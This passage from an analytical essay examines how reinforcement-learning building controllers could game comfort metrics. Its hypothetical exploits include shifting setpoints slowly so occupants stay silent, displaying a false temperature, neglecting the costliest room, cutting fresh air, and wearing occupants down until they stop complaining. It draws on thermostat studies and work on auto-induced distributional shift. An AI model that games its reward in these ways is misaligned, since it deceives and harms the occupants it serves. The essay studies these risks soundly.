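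Some overrides have little to do with the controller. Kane and Sharma studied data from ecobee smart thermostats, mainly in homes with a single occupant. People changed the setting by hand 0.9 times a day on average, and more than half of those changes corrected a setting the same person had made earlier. About 60% of the changes raised energy use. Some of the rest may have come from people turning the heating down before bed or on the way out. If such changes happen whatever the agent does, they don't alter which policy is best, but they add noise that hides real complaints and slows learning.

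A controller that learns from overrides can also learn the wrong thing from them. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households about the Nest, a thermostat that builds a schedule from its users' adjustments. One man turned the temperature down while his pregnant daughter was visiting, and the Nest started to repeat the change every day. "I feel like I've lost control over it", he said. Another suspected that he had pressed the "still at home" button so often that the thermostat had stopped detecting when the house was empty, though he later blamed the position of the sensor instead. Nine participants nonetheless thought the Nest remembered their settings well enough, while eight thought the learning worked badly. Most participants were affluent and keen on technology, so a wider sample might have coped less well.

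### Why people stay silent

People may not notice a slow change. In Kane and Sharma's data, a large cluster of overrides came within ten minutes of a setpoint change. A room can hardly warm or cool in that time, so these people had probably seen the new setting or expected it. Among the later overrides, larger corrections came sooner, after about 15 minutes on average for 8 °F (4.4 °C) and about 30 for 2 °F (1.1 °C). *Effects of occupant thermostat preferences and override behavior on residential demand response* (Kaspar, Nweye and colleagues, 2024) cites another study that linked overrides during summer events to quickly changing indoor air. An agent penalised for overrides therefore has a reason to change setpoints in small steps and keep equipment quiet.

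Small steps might also cause less discomfort. Kane and Sharma cite experiments in which people had fully adapted to a new temperature within two hours. If an occupant adapts to 20 °C and feels fine, the absence of overrides reflects her comfort and the energy saving is real. But the agent has gamed its score if she feels cold all afternoon without knowing that anything changed. The override log looks the same in both cases, and nobody seems to have used a survey to compare them, so gaming by slow drift remains a fairly plausible conjecture.

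Awkward controls also stop people from registering discomfort. One woman in Yang and Newman's study had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors, even in summer, instead of turning the cooling down. That thermostat didn't learn from its users, but an agent that judged comfort by counting overrides would have recorded her as satisfied.

Many people put on a jumper before they adjust the thermostat. In a survey of office workers reported in ACHR News' *Study says majority of workers are willing to sacrifice comfort to save energy* (2009), 69% had added or removed clothing because they were too cold or too hot. Often that solves the problem, and an agent that relies on it saves energy without doing much harm. Relying on it becomes an exploit only when changing clothes isn't enough to make people comfortable.

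If the agent's energy meter covers only the HVAC equipment, a cold occupant's desk heater improves both halves of the reward. The occupant stops complaining, and the heater warms the room without adding to the metered energy use. A 1,500 W heater running for four hours uses 6 kWh. A heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity could have supplied the same warmth for 2 kWh. The agent's score goes up even though the building uses more energy and someone has had to buy a heater. This exploit is shown by calculation, and metering the whole building would remove only the energy part of the agent's gain.

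One of the 19 Nest households had abandoned the device by the end of the study, and most of the others paid less attention to it once they had settled on a schedule. Another participant called his thermostat "arrogant" because it kept changing the temperature back after he had set it for the night. If a controller keeps reversing its user's changes, the user may stop making them. Yang and Newman cite Mozer's conclusion that an adaptive home has to teach people how it works, so that they can act when it fails. If an agent learns from overrides, teaching its users would also protect its learning signal.

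### Dummy thermostats

Building staff found ways to reduce complaints without changing the temperature long before anyone trained an agent to do it. Some installed dummy thermostats, which look real but control nothing. ACHR News' *Placebo stats* (2003) reports an informal poll on the trade paper's website in which 51 of 70 respondents said they had installed one. The respondents were volunteers, so the poll doesn't show how common the practice is. 99% Invisible's *User Illusion* gives estimates of the share of office thermostats that are fake, ranging from a few per cent to 90%.

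The first-hand stories are more useful than the poll. One respondent described an office whose staff asked for more heat on cool mornings and less in the afternoon, although the system held the temperature to within a degree or two. His team mounted a dummy thermostat beside the working one and gave the floor manager the key. The service calls stopped, and as far as he knew, the arrangement was still in place about 16 years later. Another installer ran compressed air to a dummy thermostat so that it hissed when an employee adjusted it, and he never heard from her about the heat again.

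In these cases, complaints in occupied buildings fell while conditions stayed the same. An agent penalized for each complaint has an incentive to do much the same thing, though here engineers did it and nobody measured comfort separately.

If comfort is a condition of mind, the dummy thermostats may have improved it, because someone who believes she controls the temperature may be more comfortable at the same 23 °C. The deception is a good reason to object to them even if the comfort was real, but it doesn't show that the complaint count was wrong.

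Dan Int-Hout, a former chair of the committee responsible for Standard 55, raised a stronger practical objection in an interview with ACHR News. He accepts that a dummy thermostat can sometimes satisfy a chronic complainer, but says the need for one may also indicate a fault. Poor air distribution can leave cold air around people's ankles while the air at neck height is warm. He has noticed that women tend to complain about this more than men, because they are more likely to wear nylons than thick socks. A dummy would stop those complaints without fixing the air distribution. "Sooner or later they figure it out", he adds, and after that occupants may not trust a working thermostat either.

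A learning controller could produce a similar effect if it chose both the temperature and the number on the display. Showing 22 °C while heating to 20 °C would save energy and might well prevent some overrides. No agent described so far controls the display, and this exploit is a conjecture. Designers can rule it out by wiring the display straight to the sensor.

### Asking for votes

Occupants' silence matters less if a system collects their preferences directly. Kane and Sharma mention Comfy, a product that sets the temperature of shared offices from occupants' votes instead of from PMV. *Development of a Bayesian based adaptive optimisation algorithm for the thermostat settings* describes an open-plan office where closely spaced devices collected reports of dissatisfaction for about 19 months. Researchers then used these reports to find the best thermostat settings.

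However, people tire of voting. Kane and Sharma advise limiting requests for feedback, because people have little mental energy to spare for heating costs. Fatigue would do little harm if everyone tired at the same rate, but people who have seen no result from their votes have more reason to stop. Suppose a hypothetical office has ten occupants, of whom six are comfortable and four are cold. If all of them vote, satisfaction is 60%. If two of the cold occupants stop voting, it rises to 75%, though the office is as cold as before. An agent rewarded with the average of the votes it receives would therefore score higher when dissatisfied occupants stop voting. Recording the missing votes, instead of treating the office as if it had only eight occupants, would expose the problem.

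Voters can also exaggerate. Five people might share a room and have ideal temperatures of 20, 21, 21, 22 and 24 °C. Each can ask for anything from 18 to 26 °C, and the controller sets the room to the average. If all five are honest, the room is at 21.6 °C. If the warmest person asks for 26 °C instead, it rises to 22.0 °C, which is closer to his ideal. The others have the same incentive. Once everyone exaggerates, the three who want it cooler ask for 18 °C, the two who want it warmer ask for 26 °C, and the room ends up at 21.2 °C.

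None of them can now get a temperature they prefer by changing their request. The temperature is only 0.4 °C from what honest requests would have produced, so exaggeration has had little effect on the room, but it has ruined the data. A controller that treated these requests as true preferences would estimate that everyone is at least 3 °C from comfort, and it would have no information about who would mind 20 °C.

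Setting the room to the median request, 21 °C here, removes the incentive to exaggerate. The person who wants the warmest room has already asked for more than the median, so a higher request changes nothing and a lower one can't help him. But the median also ignores how uncomfortable he is.

There is little evidence that people deliberately overstate the room temperature they want. Kane and Sharma note that occupants may raise the heating setpoint before an expected demand-response event, so that the room is warmer when the heating is cut. People also overstate what they want by mistake, because some believe that a higher setting heats the room faster. About 20% of the users in Kane and Sharma's data changed the setting more than once in a row after an initial adjustment, which is consistent with that belief. A controller that learned from such requests would aim for temperatures that the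 occupants did not want.

### Training on simulated people

Agents that learn in simulators need artificial occupants, and ones that override anything are still fairly uncommon. Dai, Wang and colleagues say in *Achieving precise cooling load management for grid-responsive office buildings considering occupant preference* that few studies of cooling loads account for overrides.

A master's thesis shows how little a complaint can tell an agent. Korkusuz (2024), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort*, simulated one person in a single-room laboratory in Amsterdam. The reward was −1 when the person complained and 0 otherwise, with no charge for energy. In each 15-minute step the chance of a complaint was

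$$P = \min\big(k\,(e^{x-2}+e^{-x-2}),\;1\big),$$

where $x$ is the person's PMV and $k$, set to 0.1, is their willingness to complain. The person was most comfortable at about 20 to 22 °C. The agent settled at about 25 °C. In a second version the person never complained at a PMV of zero, and the agent settled at about 28 °C. When Korkusuz rewarded the same type of agent with PMV directly, it held the room at about 21 °C.

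The formula explains much of this. At a PMV of zero, the person complains an average of 2.6 times a day by chance. At a PMV of 0.6, roughly where the first agent ended up, the average is 3.1. The agent had to detect a difference of half a complaint a day in a signal that was mostly noise and didn't indicate whether the room was too hot or too cold.

The overheating came from poor training on a weak signal, not from gaming. The agent gained nothing by it, since its reward ignored energy use and 21 °C would have brought fewer complaints. But if the reward also penalized energy use, the agent would have an incentive to game the same formula. At Mozer's exchange rate, letting the room cool to a PMV of −0.6 adds half a complaint a day, which carries the same penalty as using 0.07 kWh. Turning down the heating in almost any room saves more than that.

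Kaspar and colleagues built their simulated occupants from data on 701 homes in Quebec. They sorted the homes into two groups by the indoor temperature at which people changed the thermostat. "Average" occupants turned the heating up at an average room temperature of 21.0 °C, and "Tolerant" ones at 19.2 °C. They simulated a neighbourhood of ten houses, five of each type, with an RL agent controlling the heat pump in each. The reward had no penalty as long as the room was less than 2 °C below its setpoint, and it didn't count overrides.

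This makes overrides a measure of comfort partly separate from the reward, which a test for gaming needs, although the override model uses the same indoor temperature as the reward. Overrides became smaller and rarer over ten rounds of training, so the agents' learning seems to have helped the simulated occupants. The agents cut electricity use by 11% when occupants could not override the thermostat and by 8% when they could. Some of the 11% saving came from temperatures that the occupants would have rejected.

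The names of the two groups suggest that an agent might give the Tolerant homes worse conditions. Adding up the results for the three-month test gives a mixed answer:

| Total for five homes | Average | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Hours more than 2 °C from setpoint, without overrides | 161 | 137 |
| Hours more than 2 °C from setpoint, with overrides | 410 | 545 |
| Number of overrides | 248 | 444 |

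Without overrides, the Tolerant homes did slightly better when measured against their own setpoints. With overrides they did worse, but Kaspar and colleagues warn against treating the hours off target as discomfort. Each override moves the setpoint, and the room then counts as off target until it reaches the new one.

The last row, where the Tolerant occupants intervened nearly twice as often as the Average ones, is harder to dismiss. The Tolerant occupants had chosen setpoints of 19 to 20 °C, and the agent could go up to 2 °C below that without a penalty in its reward. In one of their homes the temperature fell below 16 °C before a series of overrides raised the setpoint to 22 °C. These people tolerated cooler rooms than other occupants did, but the data contained no evidence that they would tolerate a further drop.

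Even so, the agents may not have treated the two groups differently. The houses differed in age, insulation and draughtiness as well as in their occupants, and a single Average home accounted for half of that group's hours off target. Running each house twice, once with each type of occupant, would separate the effect of the house from that of the occupants.

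## Whose comfort is counted

An RL agent receives a single reward at each step, so the designer must choose how to combine the discomfort of occupants in different rooms. That choice affects which occupants the agent can leave uncomfortable with the smallest loss of reward. The reward in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* sums the degrees outside the comfort band over eight zones. Goldfeder and colleagues took a plain average over zones in sbsim's original reward, but in the newer Smart Buildings Challenge they weight each zone by the number of people in it. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on controllers that plan with a learned model of the building, also weights by occupancy when it averages PPD over zones. The total for a season also sums over hours.

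### Two rooms and four degrees

Suppose a controller can leave two rooms each two degrees outside their comfort bands, or leave one room four degrees outside and keep the other comfortable. The penalty depends on the rule:

| Rule | Both rooms 2 °C out | One room 4 °C out |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of degrees | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of squared degrees | 8 | 16 |
| Worst room only | 2 | 4 |
| Squared degrees, capped at 1 per room | 2 | 1 |

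The most common rule, which sums the degrees of discomfort across rooms, gives an agent no reason to spread discomfort evenly. Squaring each room's degrees before summing, or counting only the worst room, gives it one. For moderate discomfort, average PPD works much like the squared rule. Two rooms at a PMV of −1 average 26% dissatisfied, while one room at −2 and one at 0 average 41%.

The capped rule favours abandoning a room once it is one degree outside its band, because the room then gets no credit and further drift doesn't lower the score. The rule comes from the comfort score that Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues (2026), in *One Agent per Zone*, use to compare controllers in a simulated office with 15 zones. They trained their RL agents on a different penalty, which stops growing at about four degrees during working hours. Under that penalty, an agent still gains nothing by improving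 a room that is six degrees out unless it can bring the room back to within four.

### Why the most expensive room goes first

When the comfort penalty is the same whichever room is uncomfortable, the agent picks the room where discomfort saves the most energy. For example, a corner room might need 200 W of heat for each degree of warmth and an interior room 80 W. Letting the corner room fall four degrees below its comfort band saves 0.8 kWh of heat an hour. Splitting the four degrees equally between the rooms saves 0.56 kWh, and putting them all on the interior room saves 0.32 kWh.

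With a comfort weight, the agent either holds a room at the edge of its comfort band or turns its heating off. Suppose the reward penalizes each kelvin-hour below the band as much as using 0.1 kWh of heat. Lowering the corner room by a degree saves 0.2 kWh an hour and adds a penalty equivalent to only 0.1 kWh, so the agent keeps lowering the temperature until the heating there is off. In the interior room, a degree saves only 0.08 kWh an hour, which is less than the penalty, so the agent holds that room at the edge of its band.

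If the penalty is instead 0.05 kWh times the square of the violation in degrees, the agent lets the corner room cool to 2 degrees below the comfort band and the interior room to 0.8 degrees below it. The corner room is still colder, but both rooms keep some heating.

Counting only the worst room has a different weakness. If a broken valve leaves one room three degrees too cold, the agent can let every other room drift to three degrees below its band without any further penalty. Adding a small penalty for the total violation across all rooms would give the agent a reason to heat them again.

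Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, describe the same mechanism in general terms: a linear penalty with weight $w$ relaxes comfort "wherever meeting it costs more than $w$". They tested it with MPC in the Smart Buildings Challenge. Across 48 new buildings, a weight that had worked well on the 30 training scenarios led to nearly twice the comfort loss of a controller that treated the comfort band as a hard limit. The overall score was 11.6% worse in Phoenix and unchanged in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore, because the same weight was used everywhere while the cost of avoiding discomfort varied. They don't break the results down by room, so the results are evidence that the mechanism operates between buildings, but not that it operates within one.

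### People and hours that count for less

Weighting rooms by occupancy makes a person who sits alone easier to neglect, though it seems fairer than treating a meeting room and a cupboard alike. If the reward in the example above values each person's kelvin-hour at 0.1 kWh, the agent would heat the corner room for three people but not for one. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that a single badly conditioned zone can dominate a score in the Smart Buildings Challenge, where the penalty turns quadratic beyond five degrees. Most ordinary complaints about the cold, however, fall within the first five degrees, where the penalty is linear.

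Without occupancy weights, crowded rooms can get too little weight instead. The most crowded of the eight Moroccan zones has 8 of the 35 occupants, or 23%, but weighting all zones equally gives it only 12.5% of the total weight.

Rewards can also weight discomfort by time of day. In the reward that Kasnesis and colleagues used for their RL agents, discomfort counts in full from 7 am to 8 pm on weekdays, at 15% for the next two hours, and not at all later at night. Their evaluation covers only the 7 am to 8 pm weekday period, although they acknowledge that the simulated building is also occupied in the evening and on Saturdays. A cleaner working at 9 pm could be cold every night with little effect on the reward and none on the published comfort score.

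### Do the standard inputs fit women?

A comfort score can weight all occupants equally and still misjudge some of them. Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt (2015), in *Energy consumption in buildings and female thermal demand*, argued that the metabolic rates used in indoor climate standards are based on an average man and may overestimate women's by up to 35%. According to Science News' *Building standards aren’t to blame for chilly offices*, they measured 16 young women doing light office work and found an average metabolic rate of 48 W per square metre of body surface, compared with a standard value of 58.

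Reducing the usual figure for desk work in the same proportion, from 70 to 58 W, raises the neutral temperature in Fanger's equation from 24.7 to about 26.1 °C for people in light summer clothes. An agent that holds the room at 24.7 °C would record a PMV of zero, but the PMV for these women, calculated with the lower figure, would be −0.5.

Olesen, a Danish comfort researcher and former chair of the Standard 55 committee, replied that the standards rest on votes from equal numbers of men and women, and that the metabolic rate is only a label for the type of activity. In one set of chamber experiments, with everyone seated and in the same clothing, men preferred 25.4 °C and women 25.8 °C. In another, men preferred 25.0 °C and women 25.1 °C. Women's slightly lower skin temperature and evaporation offset their lower metabolism. He also objected that the new study had measured no men for comparison.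 He thinks women feel colder in real offices mainly because they wear lighter summer clothing. *Difference in male-female thermal comfort is due to clothing, ASHRAE says* (Fabris, 2015) reports that ASHRAE took the same position.

Olesen has the better evidence on preferred temperatures. If he is right, the 26.1 °C figure overstates the difference, because it comes from changing one input to a formula that researchers had already fitted to both sexes. But he also cites a pooled analysis in which women were 1.74 times as likely as men to express dissatisfaction, especially in cool conditions. An agent that holds a room at the cool edge of its band may therefore bother women more than men even if both prefer the same temperature. If women do wear lighter clothes, a reward that uses one clothing value for everybody will give a wrong estimate of their comfort, whatever their metabolism. Brager,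 who had argued for a more flexible Standard 55, told Science News that preferences vary far more between any two people than between the sexes, so separate inputs for men and women would remove only a small part of the error.

### Offices that are too cold in summer

Office surveys show a wide gap in thermal comfort between women and men. In *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort*, Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues (2021) analysed 38,851 responses from 435 office buildings in the United States. They found that 38% of respondents were dissatisfied with the temperature, and nearly two thirds of the dissatisfied respondents were women. Even in summer, dissatisfied people complained of cold more often than heat, and men made only 24% of the summer complaints of cold.

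The survey's respondents chose to take part, so Parkinson and colleagues also collected 16,791 tweets about cold offices. Where they could infer the sender's sex, women had sent about 66% of the tweets, although women made up an estimated 55% of American Twitter users. The researchers argue that excessive cooling, caused by low setpoints and badly configured equipment, is more to blame than women's bodies or clothes.

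This evidence concerns conventional controls, and an RL agent might well do better. Overcooling wastes electricity, so an agent penalized for energy use is rewarded for reducing it, which would help the people who are cold. In winter, the same penalty favors lower temperatures, which would make them colder. An agent that uses air movement in place of cooling is likely to please one group at the other's expense if it sets one air speed for a whole office. In the survey, a third of the dissatisfied men said there was too little air movement, and a third of the dissatisfied women said there was too much.

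Few buildings satisfy most of their occupants. *Percentage of commercial buildings showing at least 80% occupant satisfied* (Karmann, Schiavon and Arens, 2018) used an overlapping set of surveys with 52,980 occupants in 351 offices, mainly in North America. Of these occupants, 43% were dissatisfied with the temperature, 19% were neutral and 38% were satisfied. Only 2% of the buildings satisfied at least 80% of their occupants.

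That figure also depends on how votes are counted. The 2013 edition of Standard 55 counted neutral votes as satisfied, and under that rule 8% of the buildings pass. The 2017 edition also counts "slightly dissatisfied" votes as satisfied, which raises the share to 22% or 33% (the paper gives both numbers). Karmann and colleagues think the change may have been meant to measure acceptability rather than satisfaction. Acceptability is a reasonable thing to measure, but a landlord who switched from the old rule to the new one could report a large improvement without changing anything in the building.

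### Has an agent sacrificed a room?

The closest case is the crowded room in Morocco, where the SAC agent left a violation more than twice the median zone's. The multi-zone paper attributes this to the heat from so many people, which the energy-saving policy failed to anticipate. That would be a planning error. But the reward was a linear sum, so the agent may also have left the room uncomfortable because the energy penalty for cooling it outweighed the gain in comfort. The paper tests no alternative to the linear sum, and its results fit both explanations.

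Other studies report only averages, which makes the question harder to answer. In the 15-zone office, the best RL controller kept zones within their bands 84% of the time. That could mean that every room was outside its band for about a sixth of the working week, or that two rooms were never within it and the other thirteen almost always were. Yang and colleagues trained their agent for the Hebei office on average PPD, and a low average also doesn't show how the seven zones compared.

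The main controllers in Kasnesis and colleagues' study could spread discomfort across rooms. Each zone has its own agent, which plans with a probabilistic model instead of RL. The agent gives energy more weight when its room is comfortable and less when it isn't. The weights switched often, so at any moment some agents were saving energy while others were protecting comfort. A simple backup rule took over whenever a room was more than two degrees out. In a hot climate, these controllers still had the lowest average comfort of all those tested. Without figures for each room, it is unclear whether the discomfort moved between rooms or stayed in the same ones.

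Neglect can also come from weak training. Chen and colleagues trained an RL agent on a reward that gave about four times as much for comfort as it deducted for providing it, so the best policy would have kept the rooms in their bands, but the agent didn't learn to do this. The researchers conjecture that a single reward for the whole building dilutes the signal from each room. In a 126-zone office, one room four degrees outside its band raises the average violation by only 0.03 degrees, which an agent could easily miss among other changes.

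In *OccuReward*, Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) had a language model write the reward for an agent in a simulated district of five buildings. They scored the resulting temperatures by occupant rather than by room, using four profiles from the ASHRAE database. With a reward based only on energy, satisfaction was 0.85 out of 1 for young men and 0.12 for elderly women. After the language model had seen each group's score and a measure of inequality, the next reward it wrote produced satisfaction of 0.80 for elderly women and 1.00 for the other three groups, with energy costs 3.2% lower.

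The reward had no comfort term, so the low score of 0.12 isn't a result of gaming. The improvement is also hard to interpret. Zaregarizi and Yavari suggest that better use of solar power and batteries offset the energy used to provide the warmer rooms that elderly women need, but in their own data elderly women have the coolest preferred range of the four, 21.3 to 23.8 °C. That range comes from only 298 votes and records the temperatures at which comfortable women happened to be surveyed, so it may reflect the buildings as much as the women's preferences.

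Earlier work trained for fairness directly. *FaiR-IoT* (2021) added a separate learning component to mediate between people who share a thermostat. *FAIRO* (2023) sets a shared temperature as a weighted average of what three simulated people want and learns the weights. Its fairness scores for the three came within 0.0002 of each other after about 42 simulated days. Both approaches need an estimate of what each person wants, which most buildings don't have.

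Calculation shows that this exploit is possible, but none of these studies shows an agent neglecting a room because adding up discomfort across rooms kept the penalty small.

### When no temperature suits everyone

An engineer could object that unequal comfort is unavoidable in shared buildings. The Conversation's *Why is it so cold in here?* notes that Fanger's own experiments showed that no office temperature would satisfy everyone. It therefore seems unfair to accuse the agent of gaming the metric just because some occupants are uncomfortable.

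When people who share a room prefer different temperatures, no controller can satisfy them all, but the rule for scoring discomfort determines who bears it. *Researchers suggest office thermostat settings biased against women* (2015) gives rough preferences of 70 °F for men and 75 °F for women, or about 21 and 24 °C. For one man and one woman, the distances from their preferred temperatures add up to 3 °C at any setting in between, and that total can't be reduced. If the rule penalizes distance linearly, the choice among those settings depends only on the energy price, so the agent would pick 21 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer. An agent penalized for squared distance would pick 22.5 °C all year.

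The objection is much weaker when it is applied between rooms, because separate zones can have separate temperatures. Leaving a corner office cold saves energy but doesn't make the office next door any more comfortable.

Whether that saving counts as gaming depends on what the designer wanted. If she cares only about total degrees, regardless of how they are distributed among occupants, the agent did what she wanted. Most people would probably disagree with her for one of two reasons. They may think that four degrees of cold feels more than twice as bad as two, which a survey could test. Or they may think it unfair to put all the discomfort on one person even if the total is no larger, and a survey can't settle that question.

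Researchers could test whether the rule created a burden by retraining the same agent with a linear, a squared and a worst-room penalty, adjusting the weights to keep total energy use about the same. If changing the rule moves the cold out of the corner room, the rule caused it. If the same room stays cold under all three, the equipment or the building is the more likely cause. Researchers would also need to move occupants between rooms, since a room may do badly because of who is in it, as with the "Tolerant" households in the Quebec simulation.

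In Morocco, an agent trained with proximal policy optimisation kept discomfort fairly even across the eight zones, with half of them between 412 and 891 kelvin-hours. The equipment could apparently cool the crowded room, but that agent used 35% more energy than the SAC agent. Nobody has tested how evenly a controller could spread the discomfort using only as much energy as the SAC agent.

In Zaregarizi and Yavari's simulation, the four groups' preferred temperature ranges overlap between 23.6 and 23.8 °C, so on these figures their preferences do not conflict. All four groups would have scored 1.00 if the equipment could have held 23.7 °C. Zaregarizi and Yavari attribute the remaining gap for elderly women partly to limited cooling capacity.

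## What comfort scores leave out of welfare

A controller could keep every room at a temperature that all its occupants liked and still leave them with stale air and damp walls. The usual comfort scores estimate only how warm or cold people feel. They give little or no weight to ventilation, humidity and health, so an agent penalised for energy use can score higher by neglecting all three to save energy.

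### Saving energy on fresh air

In cold weather, the equipment has to heat outdoor air to room temperature. If an agent controls the outdoor-air damper and its reward counts only energy and temperature, closing the damper saves energy and costs nothing in comfort. Once conditions settle, the carbon dioxide (CO₂) concentration indoors is

$$C_{in} = C_{out} + \frac{G}{V},$$

where $G$ is the CO₂ that each person breathes out and $V$ is the outdoor air supplied per person. Someone at a desk breathes out roughly 0.005 litres of CO₂ a second, and outdoor air contains about 400 parts per million (ppm). The table applies this balance, and a similar one for moisture, to a room at 20 °C when it is 0 °C and fairly humid outside. The last column is for a poorly insulated corner where the wall surface is at 14 °C.

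| Outdoor air per person | Heat needed per person | CO₂ | Humidity in the room | Humidity at the cold corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 L/s | 241 W | 900 ppm | 32% | 47% |
| 5 L/s | 121 W | 1,400 ppm | 44% | 64% |
| 2.5 L/s | 60 W | 2,400 ppm | 66% | 97% |

A comfort band of 20 to 26 °C gives all three rows a penalty of zero. PMV improves as the room gets damper, from about −0.4 to −0.25 for someone in winter clothes, because moist air slows evaporation from the skin. Mould can grow where the humidity at a surface stays above about 80%, so the corner in the last row is at risk. By calculation, an agent can therefore game both scores by cutting outdoor air. A trial of a few days would probably miss the mould, which takes weeks to appear.

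Yu and colleagues gave their agents this kind of choice in five simulated cities. The agents set the heating and cooling setpoints and a ventilation intensity between 0.3 and 0.5, but the reward counted only energy and temperature. The lower limit kept the ventilation on, but nothing in the reward discouraged an agent from choosing 0.3 all winter. In mild weather, more ventilation can instead increase the reward, because cool outdoor air can replace mechanical cooling.

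In *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026) measured energy use and air quality in a simulated four-zone office in Tokyo. They had GPT-5, an OpenAI language model with no training on the building, set the dampers, fan and cooling valve every five minutes. Over five summer days, GPT-5 used 6.8 to 7.4% less electricity than a standard rule-based controller. But it also brought in less outdoor air and kept CO₂ within the 1,000 ppm limit less reliably, even though the prompt stated that limit. A reinforcement learning (RL) agent saved 4.5% and improved on the rule-based controller for both temperature and CO₂. GPT-5's result was not reward gaming, because it was not maximising a reward, but a comparison based on electricity alone would still have ranked it above the RL agent.

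### Adding air quality to the goal

RL researchers have included air quality alongside comfort for years. Valladares and colleagues, in *Energy optimization associated with thermal comfort and indoor air control* (2019), trained an agent on ten simulated years in Taiwan, then tested it in a real laboratory and a classroom for up to 60 people. The agent kept average CO₂ below 800 ppm and 10% lower than the existing controls did, while using slightly less energy.

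*AI-driven HVAC control optimisation for enhancing energy efficiency and indoor environmental quality* (Otoo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 143 studies of machine learning in HVAC control and reports an average energy saving of 40%. But only 8 of 130 studies used a real building or a physical testbed.

CO₂ is also a proxy. It shows roughly how much outdoor air each person gets, but not whether a new carpet is giving off fumes. An agent that ventilates according to CO₂ would leave an empty, newly carpeted room unventilated until people arrived. In one study in the review, a controller for hospital operating theatres in Hebei cut airflow by a quarter and fan power by 36%. Ventilation in a theatre helps keep germs away from open wounds, but a CO₂ reading would not show whether it was doing so.

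Designers can also use a separate rule to set the minimum fresh air instead of leaving it to the agent. In *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent only for keeping the temperature close to 22 °C. A rule calculated the airflow needed to keep CO₂ below 1,000 ppm and overrode the agent if its airflow setting was lower. In their review of building control, Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that this removes one weight from the trade-off.

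The 1,000 ppm CO₂ limit has the same weakness as a temperature band, because 999 ppm passes just as 700 ppm does. With a fixed share of fresh air, the simulated building stayed below 910 ppm at its busiest and used 2,762 kWh of cooling in a day. When the rule could reduce fresh air to the minimum, CO₂ stayed near 1,000 ppm and cooling fell to 2,609 kWh. The paper reports that this version had the lowest CO₂, but its own results contradict this. The results are also weak evidence about learning, because the training code printed in the paper moves the temperature towards 22 °C whatever the agent does.

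### Rooms that are comfortable but unhealthy

In its 2018 housing guidelines, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a minimum indoor temperature of 18 °C for the general population in temperate and colder climates. Cold rooms raise blood pressure and can worsen lung disease. Yet a colder room can still score as comfortable under Fanger's equation if people dress for it. For someone sitting at 16 °C in heavy winter clothing (1.5 clo), PMV is about −0.4, within category B. The clothing reduces the body's heat loss, but the person still breathes air at 16 °C.

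Coroners in British Columbia counted 619 deaths from the heatwave of summer 2021, and 98% of them occurred indoors. Older people are at the greatest risk from both heat and cold, and they often sense temperature changes less well than younger people. A controller that relies on votes or overrides therefore gets its weakest signal from the people who most need protection.

Designers can deal with much of this by setting hard temperature limits, as they can for fresh air. A lower limit of 18 °C requires little extra energy in a building that seldom gets that cold, and it would apply whatever clothing value the PMV formula used.

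### Why neutral is not always best

A cool breeze feels pleasant to someone who is hot and unpleasant to someone who is cold. The physiologist Michel Cabanac named this effect alliesthesia in 1971. In his experiments, people sat in warm or cool baths and put one hand in water of various temperatures. They found cold water pleasant when the rest of the body was too warm.

PMV cannot represent the pleasure of a cool breeze in a warm room, because its best score is neutral. A reward that penalises every departure from 22 °C also removes the contrast that makes the breeze enjoyable. The loss is probably small in an office, where people can go for a walk or switch on a desk fan, but greater for someone who spends all day in one sealed room.

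Some researchers vary the temperature deliberately. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a controller by Chatterjee and Khovalyg that cut heating energy by 28 to 64% while providing a changing thermal environment for 96% of occupied hours. The 96% figure doesn't measure whether occupants enjoyed the changes. Cooling is most pleasant to people who are too hot, so an agent rewarded directly for occupants' pleasure would have a reason to overheat them first. No one has reported an agent doing this, so it remains a conjecture.

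### The house that trained its inhabitant

All these omissions concern the room. A controller can also change its occupants, sometimes without anyone intending it.

*The Neurothermostat* describes the heating controller in Mozer's Adaptive House. The controller predicted when the house would be occupied and how it would respond to heat, then searched for the furnace decisions with the lowest combined cost of energy and discomfort. If Mozer came home later than predicted, the controller had heated an empty house. He later recalled that when he was at work in the evening, he would realise the house was expecting him and feel compelled to go home.

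Mozer made the prediction come true by going home. The controller then wasted less energy, although its model of him was no better than before. Its results can therefore improve because the occupant changes his behavior. The planner wasn't trying to influence Mozer, since it treated his movements only as something to forecast. The story doesn't show gaming either, because Mozer reported no measure of whether he was worse off, and leaving work earlier may have done him good.

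Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this effect in general in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will receive later. Their main example is a news recommender, which can predict clicks better either by learning what its users like or by making their tastes more predictable. They don't regard such shifts as bad in themselves. A collision alarm that works well also changes its own data, because it makes drivers brake.

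Training an agent to maximize only its immediate reward, so that it gains nothing from changing people, is an obvious precaution that can fail. Krueger and colleagues tested it with a simple game in which the agent chooses to cooperate or defect at each step. Cooperating loses half a point now and earns one point at the next step, so an agent that ignores future rewards should always defect. But in three of five runs, a Q-learning agent trained this way kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the points for having cooperated one step earlier, and it wrongly credited those points to its current action.

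If a controller keeps an office cool for a month, people may complain at first but then get used to it. Cool settings would then coincide with few complaints, and a short-sighted agent could infer that people like the cold.

Krueger and colleagues also found that agents exploited these shifts more often when an outer process repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Similarly, a company that ran 20 versions of its software in 20 buildings, and each month replaced the versions that drew the most complaints, might end up selecting the versions that were best at wearing occupants down until they stopped complaining. Rotating the versions between buildings, which Krueger and colleagues call context swapping, would help because no version would benefit for long from occupants it had worn down. Context swapping worked well in their simple tests but not in their simulated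 news recommender, and for buildings both the problem and the remedy are conjectures.

### Which preferences should count?

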